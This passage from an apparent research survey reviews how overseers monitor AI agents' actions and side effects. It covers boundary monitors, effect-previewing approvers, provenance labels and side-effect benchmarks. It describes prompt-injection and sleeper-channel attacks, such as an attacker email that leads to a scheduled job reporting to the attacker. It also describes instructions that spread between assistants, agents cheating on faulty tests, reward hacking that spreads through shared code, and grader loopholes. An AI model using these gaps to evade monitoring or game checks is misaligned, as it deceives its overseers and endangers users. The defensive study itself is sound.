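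Kairos had weaker results on two harder benchmarks. On one with open-ended tasks, it let only 1.7% of attacks succeed, but the agent completed 37.1% of tasks while under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent, because later steps often needed something the monitor was still holding. On the other, an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds and succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. These successes came from tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the attacker's text in that document as part of the user's request.

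None of these benchmarks tested the boundary. Their tools are simulated, so the researchers replaced the virtual machine with an adapter that turned each tool call into an event. The results measure how well the policy and the judge make decisions, but cannot show whether a real machine has only three exits. The policies could rely on information that a real boundary does not provide, such as which tool the agent had called and which argument named the destination. A deployed version might therefore have to defer more often or make worse decisions.

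The researchers measured how much monitoring slowed the real file and network channels. It added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is very little compared with the time a model takes to respond.

### What a recorded request means

A monitor at the boundary records traffic but loses much of its meaning. A permitted web request may be a search, a purchase or a public post. If the company lets its assistant use a code-hosting site, saving the invoice repair and publishing a comment both appear as requests to the same site.

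How much the overseer can tell depends on where the monitor is placed. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) monitors *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or use the network. At this level, a network request appears only as a connection to a numerical address, so installing a software package looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker. AgentBouncer therefore also sends traffic through a decrypting proxy, which shows the full web address and the contents.

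A language model then judges whether each action is safe and whether the task needs it. The model refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary an action seems, the more certain the model must be that the action is safe. For example, it should let an agent edit the user's shell settings if the task is to add a folder to the list the shell searches for programs, but not if the task is to update a project's description. Fixed rules and stored decisions handle routine actions to save time.

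Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 340 attacks on coding agents, some of them hidden in tools or test files that looked harmless. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. It added 47 seconds per task. But AgentBouncer's judge reads the agent's own explanation of each tool call, and a prompt injection may have influenced that explanation. *Ring-0 by Default* reports a similar weakness, a monitoring model that judges text the agent controls.

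Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, take the meaning of a request from a written list instead. They noted that a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning, whereas the request it causes usually does. Their browser extension looks up each request in an *agent sitemap*, which a website's developers would publish. Part of the example for Amazon looks like this:

| Request | Meaning |
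|---|---|
| Fetch the shopping-cart page | View the cart |
| Submit data to the cart address | Change the cart |
| Submit data to the order address | Place an order |

A policy can then allow an agent to view the cart but not place an order, or to place one order of up to $50. Enforcing the second rule requires counting orders as well as checking prices, because two $49 orders would each pass a $50 limit.

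Meng and colleagues made a sitemap by hand for 51 operations on GitLab. They wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely compromised agent, for example by trying to delete projects or steal access tokens. The extension blocked all 12, and pages took 7% to 15% longer to load. The policy forbade all of these actions, so the test shows that the extension can block forbidden actions, but not how often a policy would forbid the right ones.

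The extension also doesn't check the content of permitted actions. If the policy allows comments, the assistant could post a customer's record in one. The extension doesn't interpret WebSocket messages either. Many sites use these for live updates and often encode them in their own formats.

The sitemap, too, must be a complete inventory of the site's security-relevant actions, and its maintainers must update it when the site changes. An overseer whose agent browses freely would need one for every site. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) doubts that websites will provide such descriptions, since they have been slow to adopt even established security mechanisms.

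Iqbal's system, INTACT, records what the page itself reveals about who created each element and what that element can do. A link can open another page and a form can submit data, but an ordinary heading can do neither. The model processes one element at a time, so an advertisement's text cannot influence its decision about the checkout button. The system requires the user's confirmation before acting on anything a third party added.

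On 1,091 real web pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. INTACT can detect that a button will submit a form, but the page's structure doesn't always show what the website will do with the data.

### Showing the effects before asking for approval

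It can also be unclear what a shell command will do, since it may run code that its text does not show. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes to clean up a project and rebuild it. The same "clean" command deletes temporary files in one folder but deletes the source code and the project's history in another, so someone who sees only the command's text cannot tell which will happen.

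Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command, records its system calls and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any reading of passwords or keys.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task.
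5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one case, a user asked for a database migration, and the command for it would also have deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, leaving the tables intact.

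To test whether the reports helped, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden in a tool. Each had a *safe twin* with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that blocks everything suspicious would stop many attacks but also block the safe twins.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | – |
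| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the model remained so uncertain that it also blocked most harmless commands. Observing the effects largely solved that problem. Wu and colleagues use a model as the approver because people tire of frequent requests, and they cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code.

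The hidden tools all deleted or overwrote files, and comparing the folder before and after the command shows this clearly. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm without approval, compared with 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% with the best of six other systems. The typical report was under one kilobyte, compared with more than 60 for the raw recording, so a person could read it too.

A report describes only one run, and a tool that depends on the time or on chance may behave differently later. The report also can't show what would have happened outside the environment. If a command tries to contact a shop, the report includes the attempt and the files the command had read, but not what it would have bought.

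### Comparing stated intent with observed changes

Even a full report of a command's effects does not explain why the agent ran it. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to state its purpose before every shell command. The agent must choose one of seven types, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or making a lasting change, and give a reason in its own words. The harness then compares the files before and after the command. If the agent declared it was only collecting information but a file changed, the harness records a contradiction in a journal that the agent cannot edit.

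The researchers tested this on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which an agent could pass only by cheating. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, by changing the tests or by writing code that gave the wrong answer a test expected. The journal exposed 44 of the 49, or 90%.

But the comparison with observed changes contributed almost nothing to this result. In all 44 runs, the agent's stated reason revealed the cheating. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values "to pass the unit tests". The harness found contradictions in only three of those 44 runs. In the other five runs, the agent gave a vague or incomplete reason and the harness found no contradiction.

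One cause is that agents edited most files with a separate editing tool, which required them to give a reason but not to declare a type. The harness automatically recorded these edits as lasting changes, so there was no declared type to check. Requiring a type for edits would close this gap, but it would not catch an agent that truthfully declared a lasting change and gave a false reason for it.

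The 90% figure also covers only runs that the researchers already knew involved cheating. They read the reasons given for the relevant steps and judged whether each one disclosed the cheating. An overseer would have to find those steps among thousands of ordinary ones, and the study did not measure how often honest reasons would look suspicious.

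## Effects that pass through posts, emails and stored files

When the bug-fixing assistant posts a comment on a code-hosting site, a monitor at the machine's boundary can record the full text, but not what happens when somebody reads the comment three weeks later and acts on it. By then the assistant has finished its task, and the effect takes place on a machine that the assistant's overseer may not control.

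Any text or file an agent leaves behind can have further effects when a person or another system reads it and acts on it. If that reader also writes something, the chain of effects can continue.

### Four kinds of chain

An agent's memory entries can affect its later sessions. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, uses an agent that starts, acts for a set number of turns and then loses its whole conversation. Only its files remain, including a memory file and another file that the software inserts into the model's standing instructions. If the invoice assistant saves a note that a certain customer always pays late, next month's session may write that customer a sterner reminder, even if the note was wrong.

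Agents can communicate through files in a shared project. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents began to sabotage one another's work. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, they arranged a truce through text files and commit messages, which are meant to describe each saved change to the code.

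The reader of an email may be a person, an assistant, or both. The invoice assistant tells a colleague that the dates are now correct, the colleague's assistant repeats this in a customer newsletter, and a customer pays an invoice that is still wrong. Attackers can exploit the same route. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an attack called Morris II, in which an instruction planted in one email made each assistant that processed it leak data and forward the instruction to the next assistant.

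Anyone can read a public web page. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. After the researchers removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A shop has to publish its prices, so no overseer could have closed this channel without stopping the agents from selling. Message boards can carry more dangerous material. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents using exploits that other agents had posted to a message board.

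### Where labels disappear

Information-flow control could in principle use labels to follow data along these chains. But the agent's software stores each label separately from the text it describes, and the link between them can be lost in three places.

Suppose an employee copies two lines from a confidential file and pastes them into a support ticket. Only the characters are transferred, so the ticket system treats them as new text written by the employee, and an agent that reads the ticket cannot tell that they came from a confidential file.

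When an agent summarises an outsider's email, the summary is new text. It looks like the agent's own note unless the software copies over the labels from all its sources.

If the invoice assistant's company sends a file labelled "secret" to a partner organisation, the label has an effect there only if the partner's software can read it, interprets it in the same way and enforces it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated a group of people who each had an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact each other and only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. A planted instruction could still pass from a document into one assistant's memory, then into a new document, and from there to the next assistant. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the instruction reached 60 to 80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hand-offs. An overseer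 of any one assistant would have seen only a document arrive and, some time later, a different one leave.

The main version of this attack also needed the assistants to contact an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped it. Without that service, the instruction got less accurate each time it was passed on, because assistants paraphrased it or left parts out.

### Ten checkpoints inside one agent

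Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, studied how a single agent loses track of where a stored artifact came from. A *sleeper channel* is a route by which outside text enters an agent, stays in its memory or files, and causes an action later, when the attacker is no longer involved. In their main example:

1. An attacker emails the agent a friendly tip about running a daily health check on the computer.
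2. The agent summarises the email in its memory, including a web address that belongs to the attacker.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The software accepts it as the owner's command.

To test whether a warning would help, the researchers gave a reasoning model the stored note, marked as outside content, and the security warning that the open-source agent OpenClaw attaches to such material. The model created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials and produced nothing usable in the other. The trials covered only one model and one scenario, but they suggest that a label only the model sees offers little protection.

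The design therefore enforces labels outside the model, at ten checkpoints. Five update the labels when a message arrives, when the agent writes to or reads from memory, and when it creates or loads a skill. The other five decide whether to allow tool calls, shell commands, file changes, scheduled jobs and outgoing messages. A summary keeps the labels of everything that contributed to it, so the note about the health check still carries the attacker's label days later. An action can go ahead only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has given one-time approval for that exact action on a separate device.

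Maloyan and Namiot prove that the design works if every read and write passes a checkpoint. They have built five of the ten checkpoints, all around the scheduled-job example. They have not yet built those for shell commands, file changes and outgoing messages, which are the ones most posts, emails and stored files would pass through.

The researchers also list channels that the full design would not monitor, such as code that calls the operating system directly and data stored by browser plugins. Data that arrives through these channels has no label, so the checkpoints treat it as untrusted, which is safe. But the agent's actions can also go out through them without passing a checkpoint, so the researchers consider an enclosing sandbox mandatory.

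It is unknown how much the design would hinder everyday use. The design is prone to label creep, since after reading one stranger's email the agent would need approval for every later action on the list. The researchers plan to measure the effect on 50 ordinary tasks.

### Labels that travel between agents

When several agents share a job, a harmful request can be split into steps that each look harmless. For example, one agent fetches a password, another rewrites the text around it, and a third emails the result. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the original request and copies them along every message and hand-off. It holds back irreversible actions until a final check has examined the whole path.

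Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents completed 90.6% of ordinary tasks with SafeFlow, compared with about 95% without a defence.

The researchers then let only three of the seven labels pass from one agent to another, while the rest stayed where they started. Attack success rose to 22.8%, about the same as under a simpler policy with only four labels (22.1%), so a label that stayed where it started was little better than no label. Dai and colleagues conclude that later checks cannot recover the link between a source and a sink once the labels are lost on the way. In another test, a checker given only the local step reconstructed 63.5% of the harmful paths, compared with 89.2% when it was given everything that came before.

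SafeFlow requires all the agents to be inside one system that records their messages. If an agent emailed the password to another company's agent, which then published it, SafeFlow would not record what happened after the email. SafeFlow also relies on a language model to assign the initial labels, and the model can miss one.

### What a permitted comment can carry

Some artifacts are meant to be sent elsewhere. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) limits what an agent may do when another agent delegates work to it. Each permission specifies a purpose, data labels, and the allowed operations and destinations. An agent cannot pass on more rights than it has, and cancelling a task cancels every permission derived from it.

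One test measured how well a guard prevented AI agents from leaking data in five office workflows, such as sorting email and summarising a contract. Each workflow ran with three arrangements of agents and three ways of planting a malicious instruction, making 45 attacked runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, data leaked in 38 runs without the guard and in 9 with it. The agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks.

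DelegateGuard prevented every leak in four of the five workflows but none in code review, which accounted for nine of the 45 attacked runs and all nine remaining leaks. Code review differs from the other workflows because the reviewer has to post comments to a repository, where outsiders could read them. The guard checks who is posting, for what purpose, where, and with which labels. These can all be the same whether the comment suggests a clearer variable name or reveals an unpublished security flaw.

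Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content and length of a message. Such a monitor must make the same decision about both comments, so if it allows the harmless one, it allows the harmful one too. The tested monitor also relied on labels that agents declared, so an agent under an attacker's influence can falsely claim that its comment contains no confidential data.

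A monitor that reads the content can tell the comments apart, but the one tested blocked too much. It stopped every message containing the secret text. Nothing leaked, but only 20% of ordinary tasks succeeded, because most of them legitimately had to pass confidential material to the user or a colleague. The monitor detected the secret by a known marker, so an encoded version would probably have got through.

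An overseer could have predicted where the leaks would occur by checking which permitted destinations outsiders can read. When the researchers treated every permitted destination as internal, the guard's leaks disappeared. The list of destinations outsiders can read is short enough to write in advance, although a private repository can later become public, along with all its old comments.

### How far a chain can run

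Suppose each artifact prompts *m* further artifacts on average. The first one prompts *m*, those prompt *m*² between them, and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*), if *m* is below 1.

If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The following figures are illustrative and assume that 50 readers see each artifact:

| Share of readers who write something in response | *m* | Expected total |
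|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1.8% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1.96% | 0.98 | 50 |
| 2% | 1 | no finite expectation |

At exactly *m* = 1, every chain still ends eventually, but a few are so long that the average is infinite.

When the share of readers who behave in a given way is near 2%, very small differences in that share change the total greatly. An overseer would have to observe roughly 20,000 readers to estimate a share of about 2% to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

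A single average can also hide a loop between two kinds of artifact. Suppose each email prompts 0.2 wiki pages and no further emails, while each wiki page prompts six emails. An overseer who counts only emails that lead directly to other emails gets *m* = 0. But over two steps, one email leads to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 emails on average, so the chain can keep growing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models the spread of bad behaviour between agents as an epidemic, accounts for such loops with a separate rate for each pair of types. It also warns that the overall threshold has to be estimated for each deployment, because it can't be calculated from a benchmark that measures harm in one step.

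The formula also assumes that the supply of new readers never runs out, but in a closed group it does. In a simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, once the planted instruction had reached most of the assistants, few were left for it to spread to.

### Feedback loops

An agent can also react to the results of its own artifacts. Pan, Jones and colleagues described this in 2024, in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. In one example, a language model writes posts for a social network, sees how much engagement they get, and uses this to write the next ones. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic, although nobody has retrained the model or asked for hostile posts. The problem develops over many rounds, so a check on any single post could easily miss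 it.

*COBALT* (2026), which presents a training method for coding models, found many cases in which the latest models still exploited faulty tests while revising their programs.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that a habit of cheating on tests can pass from one agent to another without an attacker. They trained small open models on programming tasks with tests that a program could pass without solving the task, and the models learned to cheat. Other agents without this training then read some of the cheating models' programs before solving different tasks.

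After reading ten programs from the more influential of two cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5 could revise its failed programs, it cheated in 24.9% of those cases. Cheating also spread through plans written in ordinary language and through a memory that the agents shared.

The researchers next built chains in which each agent read only the previous agent's programs, so after the first step no agent read the original cheating model's programs. In one of these chains, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more on hard tasks as the chain went on. Its programs also contained more comments justifying the trick, and the justifications became more persuasive.

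Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare trick will spread. Let *x* be the share of cheating programs among those passed on, and suppose each agent reads *k* of them. If *x* is small, the chance of seeing a cheating program is about *kx*. The agent then adopts the trick with probability *θ*. Only programs that pass the tests go on to the next agent, and a share *u* of attempts pass without cheating. Each round therefore multiplies *x* by about

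*R* = *kθ* / *u*.

Suppose an agent reads five programs and has a 10% chance of adopting a trick it sees. If 80% of its attempts pass honestly, *R* is about 0.63 and the trick dies out. If the tasks are harder and only 40% pass honestly, *R* is 1.25 and the trick spreads, even though the agent is no more willing to cheat. An overseer who tests agents only on easy tasks could therefore conclude that their artifacts are harmless and miss that tricks can spread through them on harder tasks.

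### Agents reading one another's posts

Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, allows only AI agents to post. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and replies, so researchers can measure how far a post's influence spreads within the site.

Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed the first week. In threads with at least one comment, the post received 5.57 direct replies on average, each of these received 0.153, and each comment at the next level received 0.008. If every comment leads to about 0.154 others, the formula predicts

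5.57 / (1 − 0.154) ≈ 6.6 comments per thread,

and the observed average was 6.43. A post therefore prompted far more than one artifact, but the replies prompted so few that the chains ended almost immediately.

Other studies found the same pattern. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, examined 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months and found that even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three steps. Larger discussions were wider but hardly deeper, which is not what a process with *m* close to 1 would produce.

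An overseer who wants to estimate *m* from such records has to separate the levels, as Eziz did, because a plain average over finished chains will always look reassuring. A finished thread with *N* comments contains *N* + 1 items, including the post. Each comment replies to exactly one item, so the average number of replies per item is *N* / (*N* + 1), which is below 1 however long the discussion ran.

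A post can also affect agents that don't reply to it. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates, and that seven templates produced 16.1% of all messages. Some agents may have copied what they read, which a count of replies would not show. But identical text doesn't prove copying. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment independently gave a branch of their project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The duplicates on Moltbook could also come from scripts that repeatedly post the same advertisement.

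Effects outside the site are harder still to measure. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes a finding that 18.4% of posts on Moltbook contained language encouraging readers to do something. If an agent reads such a post and installs a program on its owner's computer, no new comment appears on Moltbook. The low reply rates are evidence that conversations there end quickly, but they don't show how often agents acted on what they read.

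### Records, identifiers, signatures and shared logs

Overseers have four main tools for following artifacts across these borders, and each depends on people outside the overseer's own organisation:

| Tool | What it can establish | What outsiders have to do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Which inputs and steps led to an artifact | Keep compatible records and pass them on | At the first system that keeps none |
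| Agent identifier | Which agent wrote it, and perhaps for whom | Issue identifiers, verify them and turn away agents without one | At what the agent had read and its instructions |
| Signed content | Who signed it, and that nobody has altered it since | Check the signature and keep it with the text | At the first summary, edit or pasted excerpt |
| Shared log | Which organisations wrote and read an artifact | Report what they read as well as what they write | At readers who don't take part |

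Provenance records are the most informative. NeuroTaint's graph, for example, can connect a memory entry to an action taken several days later. But a record from another company is useful only if the overseer can trust it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported any protection against tampering with the records.

Identifiers are weak if nobody verifies them. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but an investigation by the security company Wiz, cited by De Marzo and colleagues, found about 17,000 people behind them, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no way to check whether an account was an autonomous agent. In Eziz's data, only about 9% of the comments came from accounts that somebody had claimed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced most of the site's sensational posts, such as manifestos against humanity, to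 agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting.

Even a verified identifier wouldn't show why an agent wrote something. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) concludes that the posts largely reflect whatever is in the agent's context when it writes, including its identity files and instructions. But *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers of Moltbook cannot see the instructions that configure each agent.

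Zheng and Yang give an example of a validly signed payment to an attacker, which shows that a signature proves less than people may assume. Signatures work better for narrow questions, such as whether the owner approved one exact action. Maloyan and Namiot use them this way, and the approval becomes useless if any detail of the action changes.

A shared log of who read each artifact could fill the largest gap, but companies have good reasons to keep that information private. If a partner had to report every code comment its agents read, the log would reveal which products the partner was working on. Wang and colleagues list auditing that respects privacy among the field's unsolved problems.

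### Listing effects beforehand and tracing them afterwards

An overseer can list some parts of these chains before an agent starts work. Maloyan and Namiot use a rule that avoids naming every tool. It requires a check on any action whose effect leaves the agent's process, outlasts the session, or changes something that someone else will later read. For the invoice assistant, the rule covers its memory, the repository, the mailbox and any website it writes to. The overseer can also note who can read each of these and how long the contents last.

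The overseer can't list what readers will do, and often can't identify the readers. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that 85.9% of first contacts between autonomous agents on Moltbook happened because one of them came across a new post. Hardly any agent could have predicted who would read its posts.

Tracing an effect back to a post, email or file requires a record of who read it, but most systems mainly record who wrote it. A repository's history shows who changed each line, but not which agents read it. Email programs mark a reply with the identifier of the message it answers, but a new email inspired by an old one has no such mark. A web server logs each visit but not what the visitor did next, and it has no record of anyone reading a saved copy.

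Some effects are therefore easy to list but impossible to trace, while others are the reverse:

| | Traceable afterwards | Not traceable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed beforehand** | The agent's software stores a memory entry with its label and later retrieves both. | A stranger copies a secret from a comment that the overseer knew was public. |
| **Not listed beforehand** | Agents end a conflict through commit messages, which remain in the project's history. | A partner's accountant changes a payment rule after reading an AI summary of a page that quoted the assistant's comment. |

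Even in the bottom right-hand case, the overseer can limit how far an effect is likely to spread without knowing who the readers are or what they will write. In the illustrative calculation with 50 readers, of whom 2% write something in response, the expected total is infinite. If the assistant posts its comments where only 25 people can read them, and every later artifact has equally few readers, *m* falls to 0.5 and the expected total to 2.

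## Measuring what changed instead of listing the routes

An overseer can also ignore the routes and look only at what changed, by recording the state of the system before the agent starts and after it finishes, then comparing the two. If the bug-fixing assistant was supposed to edit one file and the comparison shows that three files changed, the overseer knows about two unexpected effects, whatever route the assistant used.

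### Comparing snapshots of a database

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses copies of four office services: Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Each copy keeps its data in database tables. After a task, a program lists every row that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each difference must match a change that the task required or affect only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if there is any other difference, even one that nobody anticipated when writing the task.

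Nine models attempted 224 tasks, with pass rates ranging from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek V3.2. A run can fail because the agent left work undone or because it changed something extra, so these figures don't measure side effects separately.

The copies leave out notifications, which the researchers considered irrelevant because the agent can't see them. But notifications can reach people. If an agent creates a calendar event and then deletes it, the tables end up as they began, even though in the real service the guests may already have received an invitation.

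### What CAREFUL-Bench infers from state changes

In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) used state comparison to work out what individual functions do. Their benchmark, released in November, extends the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which models call 128 functions in eight simulated services, including a file system and a stock-trading account. The leaderboard checks the final state, so a model isn't penalized for deleting a file and recreating it. None of the function descriptions indicates whether a call deletes, sends or pays for something.

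The researchers saved the state before and after each call. They used 5,188 traces, consisting of 800 reference solutions and 4,388 recorded conversations, and added 2,041 successful probes, which are test calls from a range of starting states. Three rules then classified the functions:

1. If any successful call changed the state, the function is a write. Otherwise it is a read.
2. If repeating the call never changed anything further, the write is idempotent.
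3. The parts of the state that changed are the function's footprint.

This classified 79 functions as reads and 49 as writes. As with any list built by observation, the reads are less certain than the writes, because a function that changed nothing in the tests might still change something when run from a state nobody tried.

State comparison could not settle which writes are *destructive*, meaning that they reach a third party or that nobody can undo them. Four annotators labelled the functions independently: the two researchers and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They all agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. On three, the humans took one side and the models the other:

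| Question | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Does overwriting a file's contents count as deletion? | no | yes |
| Does removing an empty folder count as deletion? | yes | no |
| Does filing a support ticket reach a person? | no | yes |

The simulator adds the same ticket to the same list no matter who is right. It doesn't include the support desk that would determine whether anyone reads the ticket.

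Kovalenko and Redchych counted a write as destructive if any annotator did, which gave 24 destructive writes. This rule strongly affects the totals. On the same recorded runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one annotator's labels and 201 by the combined labels. The models ranked in the same order under both sets of labels.

The new scoring rejects a run that contains an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write. On the basic tasks, this cut Llama-xLAM-2-8B's score from 77.0% to 62.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead.

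The simulation also omits some consequences altogether. Contacting customer support changes nothing in it, and placing an order doesn't reduce the account's balance.

### Agents that do the task and something else

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unrequested changes separately from task success. Each of its 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks comes with a list of the changes the user authorised. A program extracts every change from the record of the agent's tool calls and flags any that isn't on the list. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. All eleven models are older than today's strongest models.

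Much of this comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. The agent is supposed to ask first, so any change counts as unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had authorised. What counts as unauthorised is also partly a matter of opinion. Three people reviewed a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

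A check can miss an extra change even when the data needed to detect it is available. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions from two agent benchmarks, added an unrequested change to each, and tested whether the automatic graders still accepted them. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from colleagues who haven't paid for a dinner. The grader checked which tables had changed and matched each request to a colleague, but it didn't count the requests, so a run that sent the same request twice passed. A similar gap let an agent add the same song to a queue twice. After Abrich added a count to each grader, the graders rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

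In AppWorld's published test runs, agents made this mistake in 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request, repeating the call, although all 29 runs failed the task. At least three training methods use these graders to compute rewards on a task set that includes the dinner task, so a duplicate request there would get full marks.

WorkArena's grader relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to form fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the script's record. When the grader ran once after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

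### Penalties for side effects

Reinforcement-learning researchers had earlier tried to avoid writing a list for each task by penalising change in general. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one form:

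*R*(*s*) = *R*_task(*s*) − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *b*).

Here *s* is the state the agent has brought about, and *R*_task is the reward the designer specified. The *baseline*, *b*, is the state that would exist if the agent had followed some default course, usually doing nothing. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

One version of *d*, called *relative reachability*, measures how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Suppose a robot stands at the middle of the left side of a three-by-three grid, with a vase in the centre. The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, the middle of the right side, and loses 1 for each step.

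With the vase intact, the robot can stand on eight squares. With it broken, the robot can stand on all nine. From the start it can therefore reach 17 states, counting both its position and the condition of the vase. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only nine. With *λ* = 10, the two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Steps | Task reward | States lost | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
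| Through the vase | 2 | 8 | 8 of 17 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Around it | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The robot goes around, although nobody wrote a rule about vases. If *λ* were below 4.25, it would break the vase.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A robot that breaks the vase can no longer put flowers in it. But in a test where a conveyor belt carried sushi towards a diner, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because no later task could involve the sushi once the diner had eaten it. The researchers fixed this by counting only the future tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing.

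They compared several extra rewards in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per attempt:

| Extra reward | Took the sushi | Broke the vase | Trapped the box | Trapped boxes while collecting two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

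Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the starting state failed in the last two worlds because the tasks themselves were irreversible. For instance, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so once it had collected one, it had lost that reward and had no reason to be careful with the boxes.

These worlds were tiny, but the exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. With a learned approximation, the agent still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three when there was no extra reward.

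Nobody can count the states that a language-model agent could reach on the web. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) therefore use scores from several overseers, which can be weaker models or simple checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The system raises *λ* after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. On modified programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. But the adjustment works only if a person or program recognises the harmful outcome.

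Other attempts give the model information about effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small models on tools with declared effects, and the models' caution carried over only partly to tools they hadn't seen. In CAREFUL-Bench, adding effect hints to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of eight models.

### Choosing what to compare, and with what

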